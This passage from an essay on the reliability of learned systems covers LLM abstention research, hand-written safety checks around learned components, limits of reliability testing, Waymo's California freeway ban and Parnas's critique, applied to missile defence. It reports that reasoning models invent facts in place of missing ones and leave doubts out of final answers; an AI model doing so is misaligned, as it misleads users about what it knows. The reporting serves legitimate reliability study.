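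0.90 − 2 × 99 × (1/100) × 0.05 = 80.1 percent.

At a distance of 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Nobody knows these distances exactly in advance, so engineers rely on recent cases. In a test on temperature forecasts, Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated only on a window of recent results, and the hit rate recovered quickly after a sudden change in the data. This works for weather because the true temperature soon becomes known and a weather service can tolerate bad forecasts in the meantime.

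### Do language models know when not to answer?

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can express doubt in words and ask for missing information. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, the model should ask what the dog weighs.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) took this example and over 35,000 other unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary details or rested on a false assumption. Others had no known answer, or had an answer that had changed since the model was trained. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, so a model did not have to refuse outright. Another language model classified the responses, and agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

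Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a medical set. Model size made hardly any difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well. Training a model to reason at length made it worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the models they came from, and the decline appeared even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts. Often the reasoning included made-up facts in place of the missing ones. Sometimes it included doubts that were left out of the final answer.

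Most of those models date from 2024, but the effect of reasoning has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining than at answering, and they reasoned at length about questions they should have declined. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved their abstention.

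Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, with few unnecessary abstentions. They doubted that prompting would fix what they saw as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports a more hopeful reading. It found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, but don't abstain when those signs indicate that it isn't. If so, at least part of the fault lies in what training rewards, which developers can change.

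*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters using Kalai and colleagues' idea of stating a confidence threshold in the question. An extra line in the prompt made the models abstain more, but their abstentions did not follow the stated threshold. A correction fitted to labelled answers helped on questions from the same dataset at a threshold of 0.5. When fitted on a different dataset, it could do worse than abstaining from every question. Like temperature scaling, the correction had to be fitted on cases similar to the new ones.

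The largest models were not in that experiment, and they have improved quickly on factual questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test of knowledge and hallucination, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with 79 percent right and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12 percent wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent. This is a large gain in reliability, but the model still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

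If the more cautious Gemini 4 Carbon gets 45 of 100 questions right and 2 wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### What abstention costs

Developers can reward a model for saying "I don't know" during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But no system declines only the questions it would have got wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many useful answers were lost with TruthRL, a method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On average, the original model had been wrong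 on 84 percent of the questions that the trained model declined, so abstaining lost useful answers to the other 16 percent.

TruthRL still beat a simpler approach, in which engineers withhold the original model's least confident answers. Zhang and colleagues traced the advantage to TruthRL's better answers, as a good outside measure of confidence worked just as well for choosing which questions to decline. They therefore trained models only to answer correctly, and added a separate estimator to decide which answers to release. Their best estimator was a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the network to predict whether an answer is right. When both systems answered the same share of questions, the error rate among the answers given was on average 1.5 percentage points lower for this combination than for TruthRL.

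It also gave users a dial. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstention and retraining the model moved the share of questions it answered by less than five points in eight of nine settings. With a separate estimator, an engineer only has to change the threshold. For one model, Qwen3-8B, on a set of trivia questions, Zhang and colleagues' results work out as follows:

| Questions answered, per 100 | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that were wrong |
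|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 44.6 | 1.4 | 54.0 | 3.1% |
| 60 | 56.7 | 3.5 | 39.8 | 5.8% |
| 77 | 66.4 | 10.3 | 23.3 | 13.4% |
| 79 | 67.4 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 14.8% |

Each step down the table adds more wrong answers for every right one. Going from 46 answers to 60 adds about 12 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Going from 60 to 77 adds fewer than 10 right answers and almost 7 wrong ones, which is not worthwhile at that ratio of harm to good. By the last step, most of the added answers are wrong. Anthropic reported a similar tradeoff in two of its models. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

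A confidence threshold can't make a model reliable if the model knows too little. On a harder set of questions about less well-known subjects, the same model and probe answered only 19 percent of the questions, and 24 percent of those answers were wrong. The probe also needs examples of right and wrong answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues had to refit it after training the model, because training for accuracy often weakened the model's confidence signals.

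### Writing limits around a learned part

Engineers can also leave the learned part as it is and write rules around it. Suppose a network chooses the speed of a vehicle in a warehouse. A short hand-written program checks each command before it reaches the motor. The program cuts the power and switches on a warning light if the speed is above 2 metres per second, if a scanner reports an object within a metre, or if the scanner has sent nothing for a fifth of a second. The failure is then as visible as MYCIN's refusal of an unknown bacterium.

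A limit on outputs can prevent harm from causes its author did not foresee. The speed limit works whether the error comes from a strange reflection, a bad training example or a damaged chip, much as error-detecting codes would have caught NORAD's garbled messages. But someone still has to foresee the harm itself. A rule that checked MYCIN's prescriptions against a maximum dose would have passed its advice on cholera, because the danger was a treatment the advice left out.

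*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that plan a robot's actions would abstain from instructions they should not carry out. The models received 6,069 such instructions, each with a photograph of the scene. One was to put a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39 percent, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5 percent. Better prompting raised the robot model's rate to 93.6 percent. A model that refused every instruction would score 100 percent, so this figure doesn't show how many sensible instructions the robot model would also refuse.

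Yeke and colleagues used hand-written rules to create many of the instructions. One rule compared an object's size with a container's and marked the pair as impossible if the object was too big. An engineer could put the same rule between a planner and a gripper to stop the robot from trying to put the keyboard in the cup. But the rule got its sizes from a learned model that described the photograph, and they warned that mistakes in the description would carry over into later steps. If that model labeled the keyboard as a phone, the rule might allow the instruction. A check on a learned system is more trustworthy if it has its own source of measurements, such as the scanner on the warehouse vehicle.

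The mixed driving planner Mosaic is the best evidence that such checks work, since its hand-written check prevented more than half of the collisions it would otherwise have had. Mosaic had a forecast to check against and other paths to choose from. A program with no better option can only stop. Stopping is safe for a warehouse vehicle, but not for a car on a railway crossing, and a missile defence that shut down whenever it met something unfamiliar would let the missiles through.

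## Is good average performance enough for a system that must work the first time?

Learning from examples does not answer the critics' complaint that nobody could test a missile defence realistically before a war or repair it during one. Learning may well improve a program's chances in an attack nobody foresaw, but engineers usually estimate those chances by counting successes and failures in realistic use, which they cannot do for a missile defence. Driverless cars do have a long record of use, and it shows both the value and the limits of a good average.

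### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* each time someone uses it, and every trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, engineers can find the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate *p* by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would have more than a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in *n* tests.

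| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited British nuclear regulatory guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times a plant needed it.

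A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper limit on the probability of failure to about 1 in 6,300. Engineers who repair the fault cannot simply discount that failure, because the repair may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without trouble. Retraining a network can change millions of numbers at once, so it is even harder to argue that everything else still works as before.

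Systems that run continuously need far more testing. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for an aircraft system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

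Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect after a test with no failures. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, it has a 50 percent chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of nine thousand more is only 10 percent. Anyone who claims much more than this needs knowledge from outside the test.

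Learned generalization could count as such knowledge. If networks have coped with unfamiliar storms and unfamiliar games, it is reasonable to think a network more likely to cope with an unfamiliar attack. Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of argument for software in general. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its earlier products, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes out of five give 86 percent. Even that figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, or two problems. A good hurricane forecast is some evidence that learning would help against warheads, but no one can turn it into a figure like 1 in 10,000.

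### Thirty thousand simulated wars

The number of trials is no longer the main obstacle for a system that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli showed that the testing time depends on how often a system receives an input in use. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. If a system received one a month, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. A computer that simulated one attack a minute would simulate 30,000 in three weeks.

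In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results can be trusted.

For missile defence the largest doubt is whether the simulated attacks resemble the real one. Let *q* be the probability that the real attack differs from the simulations in some way that matters. The chance of failure in the war is then

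(1 − *q*) × (failure rate on attacks like the simulated ones) + *q* × (failure rate on other attacks)

Suppose 30,000 simulations without a failure have brought the failure rate for attacks like the simulated ones down to 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that *q*, the share of attacks unlike the simulated ones, is 10 percent, and that a rule-based program would fail in 90 percent of those. The overall failure rate is then 9.009 percent. Running a hundred times as many simulations would reduce it only to 9.0001 percent.

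Learning could reduce the other failure rate. If a network failed in only 30 percent of the attacks nobody had simulated, the total would fall to about 3 percent. That would be a large gain, and it is the best argument for using a learned system here. But I chose 30 percent only to illustrate the calculation, and the system's builders would have no better basis for an estimate. Measuring the real rate would require a sample of attacks unlike any the designers had imagined.

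Littlewood and Strigini described the cautious approach of assuming that a system fails whenever an assumption behind its testing is false. This approach puts the risk at 10 percent for both programs and ignores any advantage the network may have.

Engineers could get some evidence by leaving some kinds of simulated attack out of training and then testing the network on them, as researchers did with strong cyclones. That would measure how the network handles surprises its designers could imagine, but it would not expose an error in the simulator. If the simulated decoys all tumble unrealistically, the network learns the wrong motion and then passes a test that contains the same mistake.

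While SDI was still under way, Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues (1989) compared available software-testing methods with what the planned defence needed and recommended ways to close critical gaps. Better methods would have found more programming errors, but they could not have tested the system in a real attack.

### One fault in every copy

The 3/*n* formula also fails if the trials are not independent. Running a thousand identical copies of a program on one scenario counts as one trial, because the copies all pass or all fail.

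Shared faults can also make an average misleading when the system goes into use. Suppose two defences each stop 90 percent of warheads on average, and each faces an attack with 1,000 of them. In the first, each interception succeeds or fails independently, so about 100 warheads get through, and hardly ever more than 130. In the second, all the interceptors run the same program, which stops every warhead in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth. Tests against single warheads, each drawn from a different attack, would give both defences the same score.

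An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs and let the programs vote. Butler and Finelli considered three programs, each wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If the teams tend to make the same mistakes, the errors are not independent, and the probability could be as high as one in 100, a million times higher.

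John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that two programs are each wrong on 1 percent of inputs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 input in 10,000. But if all the errors fall on a difficult 2 percent of inputs, where each program has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, both will be wrong on 1 input in 200. Ensembles of networks trained on the same examples share this weakness.

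Testing cannot easily rule out such failures. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test will most likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could disprove that programs fail independently, but could never establish it at the reliability that aircraft need.

### A good driver in the wrong lane

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's report that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and advises some caution about the method. An 82% reduction of 841 crashes implies that the cars had about 185 injury crashes where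 human drivers would have had about 1,026, a gap too large to be luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found, over roughly 50 million miles, 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) adds that another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off California's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that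 nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

The order and the safety record are compatible. A car that drives among road workers and happens to hit no one adds nothing to a count of injury crashes. Closures are also rare enough to have little effect on an average. If a car met a newly closed lane once in 100,000 miles and handled half of those encounters badly, it would still drive 99.9995 percent of its miles correctly. The danger would fall mostly on road workers, who could be less safe than with human drivers even if everyone else were safer.

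Even 271 million miles is a short record for judging how often the worst accidents happen. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than theirs. The software would also have to stay much the same over those miles.

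Construction zones were a known problem by then. ABC News reports that Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to them, and the department said the November incursion happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. So even with a system that learns, Waymo still had to find difficult situations one at a time, and its first repairs were not enough. This pattern is common in software. Littlewood and Strigini gave figures for a command and control system whose faults were fixed as they appeared in testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, because the frequent faults had been fixed early and the rare ones remained.

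California could nevertheless limit the damage while the repairs continued. The taxis kept running on city streets, and before they return to freeways the company must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A missile defence has no easier setting in which to operate while its builders improve it. They can launch test missiles, but they choose the targets and the date, and they can't withdraw the system for improvements halfway through a war.

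### What Parnas said about learning

In 1985, Parnas exempted statistical programs from his complaint about expert systems. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he explicitly included learned programs in his criticism. He called machine-learning algorithms heuristic, meaning that they rely on rules of thumb and do not always give the right answer, and wrote that they "may fail in unusual situations". He added that incomplete or biased experience could also cause errors.

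He thought that good average performance could itself be dangerous. He wrote that some AI programs almost always work, so people learn to depend on them. A failure may then go unnoticed, and users who do notice may be unprepared to carry on without the program. The mammogram experiment is consistent with his concern about unnoticed failures, since radiologists who had seen ten correct suggestions often accepted the wrong ones that followed.

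His most useful example for missile defence is a small box that Robert Dupchak, a fellow student, built around 1964 to play a guessing game with pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, while the other wins if they differ. The box recorded its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. It beat the students consistently, but anyone who knew how it worked could defeat it. A long winning record against people who do not know the method is no evidence that the box can beat someone who does, and an enemy planning a missile attack would have a strong reason to learn how the defence works.

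The rest of the column's case against learned systems is thin, consisting mostly of stories from the 1960s and a short passage each on neural networks and machine learning. Parnas defined learning as improvement from data that a program collects during use, but developers train most current networks before release. He also wrote that conventional programs are generally more efficient than neural networks, and he cited the distorted letters websites use to block bots as proof that machines could not yet read well. Progress in speech and image recognition has made both points outdated.

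Parnas's underlying standard has held up better. Answering a reader in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, he said his concern was with programs designed by AI methods instead of being based on solid mathematical models. In the slides for *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, he advised engineers to use physics and mathematics to guarantee correctness, and collected data only to improve performance. A hand-written check around a learned driving planner follows that advice. There may be no solid model for telling warheads from unknown decoys, and if so, a programmer's hand-written guess fails his standard just as a network does.

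### People have short records too

Defenders of learned systems can reply that people and hand-written programs also fail in new situations, so it is unfair to demand proof of reliability only from learned systems. Littlewood and Strigini accepted a version of this argument, noting that surgeons are known to fail quite often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk. Waymo's comparison with human drivers follows the same logic and is persuasive for city streets.

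The human record in nuclear warning is also much too short to prove reliability. People correctly handled all four of the false alarms that Ornstein and colleagues listed. If these were independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate at which people mishandle such alarms would be 53 percent, and the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula would give a 1 in 6 chance of mishandling the next one. The list is biased too, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left nobody to record it. People have caught other false alarms, but far too few to show a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

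This makes it hard to claim that people are reliable enough, but it does not show that a machine would do better. With cars, researchers can compare crashes per mile on similar roads, but nobody has a comparable count for warning systems. The machine's failures would also probably be more alike. Two officers may disagree about a strange display, and one of them may telephone another station, while copies of the same network will all give the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini also observed that the risk of a replacement is fairly easy to judge only when the replacement behaves almost exactly like the old equipment, and a machine that launches missiles by itself does a different job from one that alerts an officer.

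They suggested designing the surrounding system so that no one part has to be extremely reliable, as nuclear plants do by using separate safety mechanisms. A warning system can have a second kind of sensor and a person with time to check it. Both safeguards are much harder to provide for an interceptor that must fire within minutes.

A government could still decide to build a defence whose reliability nobody can establish. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because defending against an enemy may require complicated technology, while guarding against the system's own faults favours simple designs. If missiles are already on their way, a defence with a 9 percent chance of complete failure is much better than none, provided it does no harm when there is no attack. The defence becomes dangerous if leaders count on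 it and take risks they would otherwise avoid.
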